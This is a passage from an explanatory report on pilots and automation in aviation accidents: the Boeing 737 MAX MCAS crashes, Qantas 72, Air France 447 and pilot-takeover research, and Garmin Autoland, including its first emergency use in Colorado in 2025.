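When the flaps came fully up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 10 seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain called for the flaps to come out again and began to trim back. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, so it was inactive for almost two minutes. The crew apparently didn't know that extending the flaps had stopped it. They retracted the flaps with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS started again in the same second that the flaps reached the up position.

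Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS activated 21 times, and the captain trimmed back each time. For about the first half of that time, the first officer was reading the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The captain had asked for it before MCAS restarted, and the first officer had taken more than a minute to find it. The controller, who knew only that the flight had a control problem, kept issuing new headings. Neither pilot identified a runaway stabilizer.

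The captain then asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline records the reply, "I have control", but no mention of the trimming that had kept the aircraft level. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for a total of about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10, which moved the stabilizer from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer was soon pulling with 93 pounds (42 kg) of force and twice said the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to the controller about altitude, answered that it was OK. The recording ended 54 seconds after the first of these MCAS activations began.

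### Ethiopian 302

The FAA described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading in an emergency directive on 7 November 2018. It told pilots to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the stabilizer trim switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines recorded that it had revised its flight manual accordingly.

The Ethiopian investigators' *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022) covers a flight of about six minutes. Just after liftoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack vane's reading jumped to 74.5° while the right one read about 15°, and the captain's stick shaker started. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and on the third attempt it stayed on for 32 seconds. The autopilot lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed that the false angle had made too high, then disconnected.

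Four seconds later the flaps were up, and events moved quickly:

| Time after MCAS first started | What happened | Stabilizer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 s | First MCAS activation; captain pulls with about 90 pounds | 2.1 units |
| 14 s | Captain trims nose-up for about two seconds | 2.3 units |
| 22–37 s | Second activation; captain interrupts it and trims nose-up for nine seconds | 2.3 units |
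| 38 s | First officer suggests the cutout switches; captain agrees | 2.3 units |
| 43 s | Third activation has no effect | 2.3 units |
| 3 min 11 s | Crew has switched the motor back on; two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 units |
| 3 min 21 s | Fourth activation, lasting about five seconds | 1.0 unit |
| 3 min 44 s | Recording ends | |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer at half the 4.6 units it had been at before the first activation. For two and a half minutes, the crew pulled with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg). The nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported within ten seconds that it wasn't working.

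The captain said that pulling together wasn't enough. The voice recorder then picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches being returned to normal. During the fourth activation, the crew's pull weakened from 100 pounds to 78. The nose dropped from slightly above the horizon to almost 8° below it in three and a half seconds. The aircraft was diving at more than 40° and about 500 knots when the recording stopped.

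### Why trimming by hand became so hard

The cutout switches disconnected MCAS and the pilots' electric trim together. Once the crew had used them, the only way to correct the stabilizer was the trim wheel, and the pilot turning it had to work against the air pressing on the tail. That load grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. The aircraft was flying at 267 knots during the first activation and about 367 knots shortly before the last one:

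*increase in load = (367 ÷ 267)² ≈ 1.9*

The load had nearly doubled for the same tail angle. Pulling on the column added to the load, because the raised elevators pushed the stabilizer the wrong way. Relaxing the pull would have made the wheel easier to turn but let the nose drop, and the aircraft was only about 1,500 feet above the airfield when the crew used the switches.

The speed was high partly because the engines stayed near takeoff thrust, about 94% on the cockpit gauge, for most of the flight. The false vane readings contributed to this too, because the flight management computer detected that the airspeeds from the two sides differed and stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, with no explicit alert. The captain's display showed an airspeed that was too low and a minimum safe speed above the aircraft's maximum of 340 knots. From that point on, an overspeed warning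 sounded while the stick shaker was still warning of a stall. Reducing thrust corrects an overspeed but is dangerous near a stall, so the crew first had to work out which warning was false.

### What certification assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake and classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". According to the NTSB, Boeing chose this class because it expected pilots to notice the moving trim wheel or the heavier control column, trim back immediately, and treat continuing nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume such an immediate response. Because the hazard class determined how strict the safety requirements were, Boeing's assumption about pilots affected how much protection MCAS was required to have against its own faults.

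Boeing tested an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator by moving the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. It didn't simulate the vane's false reading, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude disagreement, and could give the trim their full attention.

The recorded response times were much less reassuring. The first nose-up trim came 11 seconds after MCAS started on Lion Air 610 and 14 seconds after it started on Ethiopian 302, in both cases after the first activation had finished. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches after 38 seconds. The crew of Flight 043 used them only after three activations, and the crew of Flight 610 never used them.

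Once the Lion Air captain had begun countering MCAS, he made each correction within seconds, much as Boeing had expected. Boeing also expected repeated trimming to lead the crew to the right diagnosis, but it did not. A classic runaway stabilizer keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed and then stayed inactive for five seconds, which may have made it look like a different problem. In terms of the time condition, the captain had time to notice and act, but not to understand the problem while flying the aircraft and dealing with false warnings.

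The investigators found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. Their seven recommendations called for manufacturers to consider every alert that a fault sets off. They also called for the FAA to develop tested methods for checking what pilots will do, along with standards for systems that show crews which action comes first. Such methods were already lacking in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design. GAMA (2023), a report by an association of aircraft manufacturers, still listed flight-crew assumptions and pilot response time among twelve topics for its recommendations.

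### Crew performance or design?

Flight 043 is evidence that training and crew response mattered, because its pilots overcame the same fault with an existing procedure and no knowledge of MCAS. The Ethiopian crew also had the FAA directive, yet they left the thrust high and switched the trim motor back on against its instructions. Their first officer had only 361 flying hours. Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air 610 crew had weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication, which instructors had already noted in training.

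NTSB (2023) objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance played a greater role than the design and certification mistakes. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, says in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that by focusing on Boeing, investigators lost a chance to learn why the crew didn't act effectively.

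Amdeye Ayalew, who led the Ethiopian investigation, blamed Boeing for not disclosing the problems with MCAS early enough (Africanews, 2022). The Indonesian investigators called the design and certification of MCAS inadequate and noted that neither the flight manual nor pilot training had mentioned it. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the investigators saw Boeing as the catalyst but concluded that the crash would not have happened without other factors.

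The design seems to deserve most of the blame. The crew of Flight 043 recovered, but they had a third qualified pilot who was free to watch where the aircraft was going. The Ethiopian pilots found the right procedure in 38 seconds, while a stall warning shook the control column, but it left them with a stabilizer they couldn't move. They turned its motor back on only after the trim wheel and more than two minutes of pulling on the column had failed. Leaving the thrust high is harder to excuse, although the false data had made the speed readings contradictory. Better training might well have saved either of the flights that crashed, but it would still have relied on pilots to catch, under pressure, a fault that the software could have detected by reading the second vane.

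### The redesign

The MAX was grounded worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. Boeing described the main changes in October 2019, and Shepardson (2019) reported the FAA's figure for how closely the two vanes must agree.

| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| MCAS can't operate if the two vanes differ by 5.5° or more | One false sensor could set it off. The vanes differed by about 21° on Lion Air 610 and up to 59° on Ethiopian 302. |
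| MCAS activates only once per event | Repeated activations wore down the crew and added up. Lion Air 610 had more than 20. |
| The pilot can always overcome MCAS with the control column | The stabilizer could move so far that pulling wasn't enough. |
| "AOA DISAGREE" works on every MAX | Neither pilots nor engineers had a message pointing to the vane. |
| New manuals and training | Pilots on Lion Air 610 had never heard of MCAS, and nobody had practised the fault with all its false warnings. |

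The first change alone would have prevented both accidents. The next two limit the damage if the comparison fails, for instance because both vanes freeze at the same wrong angle. With only two vanes, the software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which vane is right, so it turns MCAS off. This is reasonable because an airliner rarely gets close enough to a stall to need MCAS. A bad vane can still start the stick shaker and corrupt one pilot's airspeed reading, so the training still matters with the new software.

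### Qantas Flight 72

A decade earlier, false readings had also caused an Airbus A330 with three independent sources of angle-of-attack data to pitch down. The Australian investigators' report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), describes the flight from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, with 303 passengers and 12 crew aboard. At 37,000 feet, one of the three units that supply air and motion data began sending spikes, brief wrong values mixed in with good ones. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots received a stream of warnings, most of them false.

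Two minutes later, the flight control computers treated a spike in the data as a dangerously high angle of attack, and envelope protection pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft pitched to about 8.4° below the horizon and lost 650 feet, and almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes after that, the aircraft lost another 400 feet in a second, milder pitch-down. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been seated with their seat belts unfastened.

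The computers compared three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed sharply from the other two values, the computers ignored the new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through just as that period ended. For example, if the true angle was 2° and the spike read 50°, the average would be 26°, far above the angle at which the wing stalls.

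The faulty unit had probably been attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another, and it marked the results as valid. The investigators never found the trigger. They considered software errors, temperature, vibration and radio interference, including from a naval transmitter near the flight path, and judged each unlikely. They couldn't confirm or rule out a high-energy particle from the atmosphere hitting a chip. The fault had appeared only three times in 128 million hours of operation, and the weakness in the computers' logic had made an aircraft pitch down only once in 28 million flight hours. Design reviews, simulations and tests in the early 1990s had not revealed the weakness.

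The investigators called the crew's response timely and appropriate. The pilots brought the aircraft back to 37,000 feet, worked through the failure messages, and diverted to Learmonth on the coast of Western Australia because people were badly hurt and the nose might drop again. They landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

The Qantas pilots were also in a much better position to recover than the MAX crews. No pilot could have understood and countered a two-second command before it threw people out of their seats, but it ended on its own and left the aircraft controllable. The aircraft lost less than 2% of its altitude in the first pitch-down. The other two data units worked normally throughout, and the pilots didn't have to fight a stabilizer that was far out of trim. Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault and later rewrote the logic that had let the spikes through.

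## Air France Flight 447: pilots take control after the autopilot disconnects

Ice blocked all three speed probes on Air France Flight 447 almost at once, whereas Qantas Flight 72 still had two good data units after the third failed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take control. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone aboard. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus* (2012), the official French account, the aircraft was intact on impact and its engines were running fast. All the automation was conventional software.

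### Three iced probes

The A330 measures its speed with pitot probes, heated tubes that face into the airflow. Computers calculate the speed from the difference between the pressure in the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. High in a storm cloud, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater melts them. The pressure in the tube then drops, and so does the displayed speed, usually for a minute or two. In an example from the BEA, an A330 cruising at 272 knots would show a speed of 97 knots and an altitude about 300 feet too low.

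Each probe supplies a separate system, so one broken probe does little harm. But ice can cause a common-cause failure, in which several probes fail together, and on Flight 447 it disturbed all three speed readings within about four seconds. The autopilot needs at least two valid speed sources, so it disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC, and the automatic throttle disconnected soon after. The flight computers also switched to a form of alternate law with direct control in roll and no protection against a stall.

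The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 flying hours. The pilot monitoring had 6,547 flying hours and much more experience on this type of aircraft.

| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Pilot flying says "I have the controls", then moves the stick left and back |
| 5–8 s | Stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
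| 11 s | Pilot monitoring says "we've lost the speeds"; the nose is rising towards 11° |
| 31 s | Left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots; aircraft is above 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 s | Stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds; pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls back |
| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots; aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
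| 1 min 37 s | Captain returns; seconds later, the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops |
| About 2 min 12 s | Pilot flying lowers the nose; the stall warning returns |
| 3 min 27 s | Pilot flying remarks that they are about to reach 10,000 feet |
| 4 min 12 s | Ground-proximity warnings begin |
| 4 min 23 s | Recording ends, with the aircraft falling at 10,912 feet per minute |

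The aircraft had been cruising at 35,000 feet, and for a short time it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. At that height the engines can't sustain such a climb, so the aircraft was exchanging speed for altitude. Ignoring thrust and drag, the exchange follows this formula:

*speed after² = speed before² − 2 × 9.81 × height gained*

The aircraft was cruising at about 237 m/s through the air (461 knots; the displays show a lower speed in thin air). Climbing 3,000 feet (914 m) would by itself cut this to about 196 m/s, a loss of some 80 knots. Drag slowed the aircraft further, and the engines were set to less thrust than level flight needed because the crew had just slowed down for turbulence. The margin was small even before the climb, since at Mach 0.8 only about 1.5° of angle of attack separates normal cruise from the stall warning.

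### Where the takeover broke down

A pilot who takes over has to notice that something has changed, understand it, stabilise the aircraft and decide what to do next. Pilots can't wait until they fully understand the problem to stabilise the aircraft, and airlines train them to control the flight path before they diagnose a fault.

Both pilots noticed immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, because a loud alarm sounded. The incorrect speed readings were much less conspicuous, and eleven seconds passed before anybody mentioned them.

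A gust rolled the aircraft 8° to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying overcorrected and kept swinging the stick from side to side while pulling back. BEA could not establish why he kept pulling. He had wanted for some time to climb out of the cloud, and the sudden alarm may have shocked him. Because of the ice, the instruments also falsely showed that the aircraft had lost about 300 feet and was descending at 600 feet per minute, which he may have tried to correct.

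The investigators simulated the same minute without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft slowly rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed, so small corrections to keep the wings level would have been enough at first.

Both pilots said that something was wrong with the speeds, but neither connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised that procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but without the stream of messages that appeared on Flight 447. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, but none identified the speed readings as the cause. One gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think the aircraft was in danger of flying too fast.

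An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The pilot monitoring tried to help by switching the right-hand display to another data source. The original source was about to become correct, so the switch meant the pilot flying saw a false speed for longer.

The pilot monitoring worked out from the instruments that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague to descend. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. After about 12 seconds, the pilot monitoring went back to looking for the fault, probably because he thought the correction was under way.

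When the stall warning returned, the pilot flying selected full thrust, as for a stall. He later selected idle thrust, as for excessive speed, and also tried to extend the speedbrakes. Air noise and shaking may have made him think the aircraft was too fast, and as the probes cleared, an arrow on his display falsely indicated strong acceleration. Recovering from a stall at altitude requires lowering the nose, but he mostly held it up.

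His display also showed bad guidance. The flight director, a pair of green bars that show a pilot where to steer, had disappeared with the speed data, but it came back automatically whenever two sources agreed. For ten seconds the bars guided him towards a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the aircraft's existing rate of climb. Later, while the stall warning sounded, they still guided him to climb, at 1,400 feet per minute.

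When the captain returned to the cockpit, the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, the same altitude as when he had left, but it was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. The copilots told him they had lost control and had tried everything. He had missed the climb that explained the situation, and he had little time to ask about it. The angle of attack was soon above 40°. BEA thought that only a very determined crew that understood the stall might have recovered the aircraft from that point.

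### Why the stall warning stopped and came back

The A330's stall warning consists of a voice calling "stall, stall", a cricket-like sound and a general warning light. It depends on the angle-of-attack vanes, which are unreliable in weak airflow. If all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the vanes' readings as invalid and switch the warning off to prevent false alarms.

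On Flight 447 the speeds fell that low a second time, after the ice had gone. The aircraft was falling with its nose up, so the air met it largely from below and little of it entered the forward-facing probes. The last recorded values give an idea of the geometry. The aircraft was moving forward at 107 knots and down at about 108 knots, with its nose 16° above the horizon:

*descent angle = arctan(108 ÷ 107) ≈ 45°*

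*angle of attack ≈ 16° + 45° = 61°*

This ignores the wind, but it is far beyond any angle at which an airliner's wing works properly.

When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots, the angle-of-attack readings became valid again and the stall warning restarted. The correct action therefore set off an alarm, and pulling back could silence it. The warning restarted ten times before impact. The interruptions probably confused the captain, who had just arrived. They can't explain the loss of control, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds and nobody on the flight deck had mentioned it.

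The two fragments of warning in the first ten seconds had a different cause. The angle that triggers the warning depends on the Mach number, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. With all three probes iced, the computers calculated a very low Mach number and raised the trigger angle to about 10°, which cut off a warning that should have lasted about five seconds. Each fragment lasted less than a second, which may have made the warning easier for the pilots to dismiss.

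### What the other pilot could see

In most airliners with conventional controls, the two control columns move together, so each pilot can see and feel what the other is doing. The A330's sidesticks are not linked, and each is on the outer side of its pilot's seat, where the other pilot can't easily see it. The aircraft was also flying in cloud at night, so the pilot monitoring couldn't see the horizon. He had to infer from the instruments what his colleague was doing, while also reading fault messages.

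The pilots also failed to coordinate the handover of control aloud. Ninety-two seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot monitoring said "controls to the left" and took priority for his sidestick. The pilot flying took priority back almost at once without saying anything. Two minutes later, both pilots were moving their sidesticks at the same time.

Linked controls would probably have revealed sooner that the pilot was pulling back, but they don't guarantee a recovery. Four months before Flight 447, the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop with linked columns responded wrongly to a stall warning, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. In 1974, the crew of a Northwest Boeing 727 left the probe heating off, and ice made the displayed speed too high. They mistook the stall warning's shaking for a sign of excessive speed, tried to slow down, and stalled. US investigators then recommended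 that pilots rely on pitch attitude when the airspeed reading is doubtful.

### Crews that kept control

Pilots had survived this failure before. The BEA studied 13 other cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and the closely related A340. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. All 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelope. Apart from five deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Every crew later got the autopilot back.

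These flights show that an ordinary crew could handle the failure, but not that crews understood it. Four crews failed to recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable, and the investigators found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure for it. Most held the cruise attitude or descended, which worked because the ice soon cleared. In seven cases the crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event, twice when the two speeds it relied on matched but were both wrong.

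Thirteen successes are also too few to show that the risk is low. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate of losing control could be as high as one in five (at 95% confidence). But the investigators chose flights for which they had crew reports, which excludes crashes with no survivors.

An earlier flight, an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, came closer to disaster in November 2003. At least two probes iced up, and both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected. The nose reached 13° and the angle of attack 10°. But each time the stall warning sounded, the pilots pushed the nose down hard, and the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. Their first reaction was much like the one on Flight 447, so their response to the warning seems to explain the different outcome.

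On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the crash, overturning a 2023 acquittal. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. The prosecutors' allegations included poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026).

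AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) adds that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002, according to the agency's investigation. Airbus and Air France both said they would appeal.

The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the flight recorder data, since the aircraft would have stayed near its cruising altitude if the pilot flying had not changed the pitch. But other crews had also missed the procedure and doubted the stall warning, so much of what went wrong was predictable.

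### Experiments on pilots taking over

Startle is a reflex response to something sudden, such as a loud alarm. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what happens, and it can last much longer. EASA, the European aviation regulator, warns that pilots experiencing either can drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

Practice helps less when the emergency looks unfamiliar. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) summarises a study in which Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. The Flight 447 crew faced the same difficulty, because the unreliable airspeed they met took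 a different form from the one they had practised.

In a second experiment, on which skills fade, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine flights in a 747-400 simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The researchers varied the automation from full autoflight to flying by hand without the flight director, introduced failures, and counted significant deviations in speed, altitude and course. They also asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

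Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It* reports that the pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying had held up well, even among those who said they seldom practised. Their ability to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display had declined. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like riding a bicycle, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think. Casner and colleagues described an older experiment in which cognitive skills deteriorated significantly after four months without flying.

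The simulator result complicates the common view that automation makes pilots forget how to fly. In a 1998 Australian report cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, 43% of pilots surveyed said their manual skills had declined since they moved to highly automated aircraft. Neither result settles the matter, because pilots may misjudge their own skills and the simulator sample was only 16 people. Flight 447 doesn't contradict the simulator result, because neither copilot had trained to hand-fly at high altitude and so had no such skill to retain. At that altitude, the same stick movement affects the aircraft differently than it does near an airport.

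Reaction times suggest that the crew had little time to respond. In *Test pilot and airline pilot differences*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues found that airline pilots took an average of 42.6 seconds to react to unreliable airspeed, compared with 23.4 seconds for test pilots. On Flight 447, the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The comparison is rough because reacting in an experiment may not be the same as regaining control. Still, an airline pilot who first made the aircraft climb and then took the average 43 seconds to respond would have had almost no time left before that warning.

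### Remedies

The most direct remedy is a probe that copes better with ice. After the crash, Airbus replaced the type of probe used on Flight 447, and regulators changed the rules for speed sensors. These changes make such takeovers rarer, but pilots still need to be ready for other causes of false airspeed readings, such as the insects that probably blocked a probe on a Boeing 757 in 1996.

Upset training teaches pilots to recover from stalls and unusual attitudes. The Flight 447 copilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two sessions for the A320, at about 10,000 feet and when they expected the warning. The experiment with 18 pilots supports varying the exercises and sometimes running them without notice. One startle-training experiment described by the Flight Safety Foundation recreated conditions close to those of Flight 447, including iced probes, the loss of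 the autopilot and a momentary stall indication in cruise.

The form of simulator stall training may have only a limited effect on how pilots handle a surprise stall. TNO (2022), a Dutch research organisation, compared two kinds of training, "Freeze" and "Dynamic", by testing pilots with a surprise stall. The two groups performed much the same, except that the Freeze group tended to push the nose down more firmly and the Dynamic group tended to be better at telling stalls from other situations. The researchers also warned that stalls practised at a pilot's own pace may be too different from real ones.

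More manual flying is often recommended, but the evidence favours some kinds over others. Hand-flying a routine approach with the flight director on mainly exercises the skills pilots are least likely to lose. Flying without the flight director or map makes pilots work out for themselves where the aircraft is and what it is doing. Simulator practice at high altitude would provide training that Flight 447's copilots lacked.

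Better displays would help pilots understand the situation. The A330's computers correctly detected that several probes had iced over, but the crew saw only the consequences of that check. A single message identifying the airspeed as unreliable could have led them to the procedure for that failure. BEA also questioned whether the flight director should reappear by itself, and suggested that showing the angle of attack could help pilots make sense of a stall warning. These proposals come from reconstructing the accident, which is weaker evidence than a trial with pilots.

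A more gradual disconnection would help during the first minute. An assistant could hold a safe pitch and thrust while the crew assessed the situation, instead of giving up the controls as soon as the airspeed readings disagreed. It wouldn't need airspeed for this, because the inertial units that measure attitude were still working, and pilots following the printed procedure set pitch and thrust in the same way. The ice usually melts within a minute or two, though one of the 13 earlier cases lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

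The assistant would have to choose those settings carefully. When the automatic throttle disconnected on Flight 447, it locked the engines at 84% on the cockpit gauge, but level flight needed 95%. In the control law then active, the A330 can slow to a stall without anyone touching the stick, so an assistant that held the last settings could also have stalled the aircraft, though more slowly than the pilots did.

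## Garmin Autoland: the aircraft lands itself when the pilot cannot

On Flight 447, two pilots had to take over when the autopilot disconnected. Garmin Autoland handles the opposite case, in which the pilot of a small aircraft can no longer fly. It picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. A conscious pilot can cancel it at any time.

Some of Bainbridge's objections to human backups don't apply to Autoland. Software doesn't lose skill through lack of practice, and the avionics are already tracking the aircraft's position when Autoland takes over. But Autoland can only replace a pilot who can't fly, and it needs a working aircraft to do so.

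The Air Current traces the idea to a Learjet that lost cabin pressure in 1999. It flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew, then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. By about 2011, Garmin had the navigation, synthetic speech and digital autopilots that an automatic rescue would need. Its engineers first tried to land using GPS alone, but the results varied with signal quality, according to Twin & Turbine (2019). They added a radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, and made the first automatic runway landing in February 2016. The FAA first certified the system in May 2020, on the single-engine Piper M600.

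Autoland is conventional automation, even in the way it chooses an airport, and not an AI co-pilot.

### From activation to engine shutdown

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a marked button. It also starts automatically after a loss of cabin pressure, after a long period without pilot input, or when the autopilot has levelled an erratically flown aircraft and the pilot still doesn't respond. On the piston-engined Cirrus SR G7+, the limits are 30 minutes without pilot input and one minute in the levelling mode, according to Mike Goulian Aviation's *Understanding the G7* (2025).

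Pressurised aircraft with Autoland also have Emergency Descent Mode, which brings the aircraft down to thicker air before the people on board pass out. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) gives the default settings: a 90° left turn and a descent to 15,000 feet. If nobody has switched the mode off by then, Autoland takes over. The rest of the sequence runs as follows:

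1. A short delay gives the pilot a chance to cancel. It lasts up to 10 seconds after a button press and two minutes after an automatic activation.
2. Autoland sets the transponder to 7700, the emergency code, and broadcasts a Mayday call. It normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic.
3. It looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. It ranks the candidates by factors such as runway length, wind, weather and terrain.
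4. It flies to the start of the final approach, circling there to lose height if necessary. Within 12 nautical miles of the airport, it announces its position and runway on the local frequency every 90 seconds.
5. It lowers the flaps and landing gear and follows a satellite-guided approach. The radar altimeter helps it time the flare, in which the nose rises just before touchdown.
6. It brakes to a stop on the runway centreline, shuts down the engines on most types and announces that the aircraft is blocking the runway.

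Screens and a recorded voice tell passengers what is happening and how to talk to controllers. The pilot can cancel Autoland by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot key on the panel. According to King Air Magazine (2025), a single press is enough on the King Air, and the screen then shows passengers how to restart Autoland in case somebody cancelled it by accident.

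### A lower standard for a last resort

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, using duplicated or triplicated systems and specially equipped runways. Garmin thought those requirements would make Autoland too expensive for small aircraft. Phil Straub, who heads its aviation business, told The Air Current that regulators accepted lower reliability because a flight whose pilot can no longer fly has little chance of ending well anyway. He declined to say which requirements they had relaxed.

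The reasoning depends on how rarely anyone needs the system:

*chance of a crash = chance that the pilot is incapacitated × chance that Autoland then fails*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in a million, and that all of those flights would crash without Autoland. An Autoland that fails once in 100 uses would cut the risk of such a crash to one flight in 100 million.

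The same system would be a poor choice for a healthy crew. If the crew would crash in one in 10,000 comparable emergencies, handing over to Autoland would make a crash 100 times as likely. Even if the crew caught 90% of Autoland's failures, the risk would be ten times as high as if the crew flew the landing itself.

### Colorado, 20 December 2025

Both pilots were awake when Autoland was first used in an emergency. Their aircraft was a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984 and retrofitted with Autoland ten months earlier. They took off from Aspen at 1:43 pm with no passengers.

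AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* includes a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, which says the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks at once, and Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically. The pilots decided to leave the system on and watch it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

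AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* reconstructs the flight from tracking data and tower recordings. The aircraft turned northeast and descended to 18,000 feet. At 2:05 it was still at that height, over high ground about 25 nautical miles from Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. It most likely stayed above the default 15,000 feet because of the mountains. It flew a wide descending circle near the airport and landed at about 2:20. Neither pilot needed treatment, and the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the next day.

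The FAA opened an investigation, and the NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether to do the same, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. In those statements, neither agency gave a cause for the pressure loss or any findings about the crew. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its analysis in January 2026, so the explanation of their choice comes from their employer.

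### A false report of incapacitation

As the King Air approached, a synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" on the tower frequency. The operator later said the report of incapacitation was incorrect and came only from the automated messages.

Autoland could not determine the pilots' condition. According to Garmin's *Autonomí Autonomous Safety-enhancing Technologies*, Emergency Descent Mode monitors cabin pressure, pilot interaction with the aircraft, or both. Neither measures consciousness. A pilot might leave the disconnect button alone after fainting or after deciding to let the system continue. The radio script doesn't cover the second case, although a phrase such as "pilot condition unknown" would have been accurate. Detecting incapacitation is also a problem for proposals to leave one airline pilot alone in the cockpit during cruise.

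The pilots had trouble correcting the message. Niles reports in *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions* that a podcaster flying nearby recorded what seems to be one of the pilots on the emergency frequency. With Autoland engaged, the crew could not switch to the controllers' normal frequencies. They apparently didn't know why until another pilot explained over the radio that they would have to cancel Autoland first. Garmin had expected frightened passengers to be using the radio and designed the controls to keep them away from anything that might disconnect the system.

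The tower controller therefore described the King Air to another pilot as "nordo", meaning without a radio. About a minute before landing, the controller cleared it to use any runway, in case somebody on board could hear. AOPA found no human voice from the aircraft on the tower recording. The automated call had also predicted a landing in 19 minutes, but by AOPA's timings the aircraft landed about ten minutes after the call.

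The mistake did little harm that day. It sent rescuers to a medical emergency that didn't exist, but the controller had to clear the runway whether or not the pilots were conscious, because Autoland doesn't respond to controllers' instructions and stops on the runway. If the runway had been blocked, the mistake could have mattered much more, because the controller didn't know that two pilots on board could steer away.

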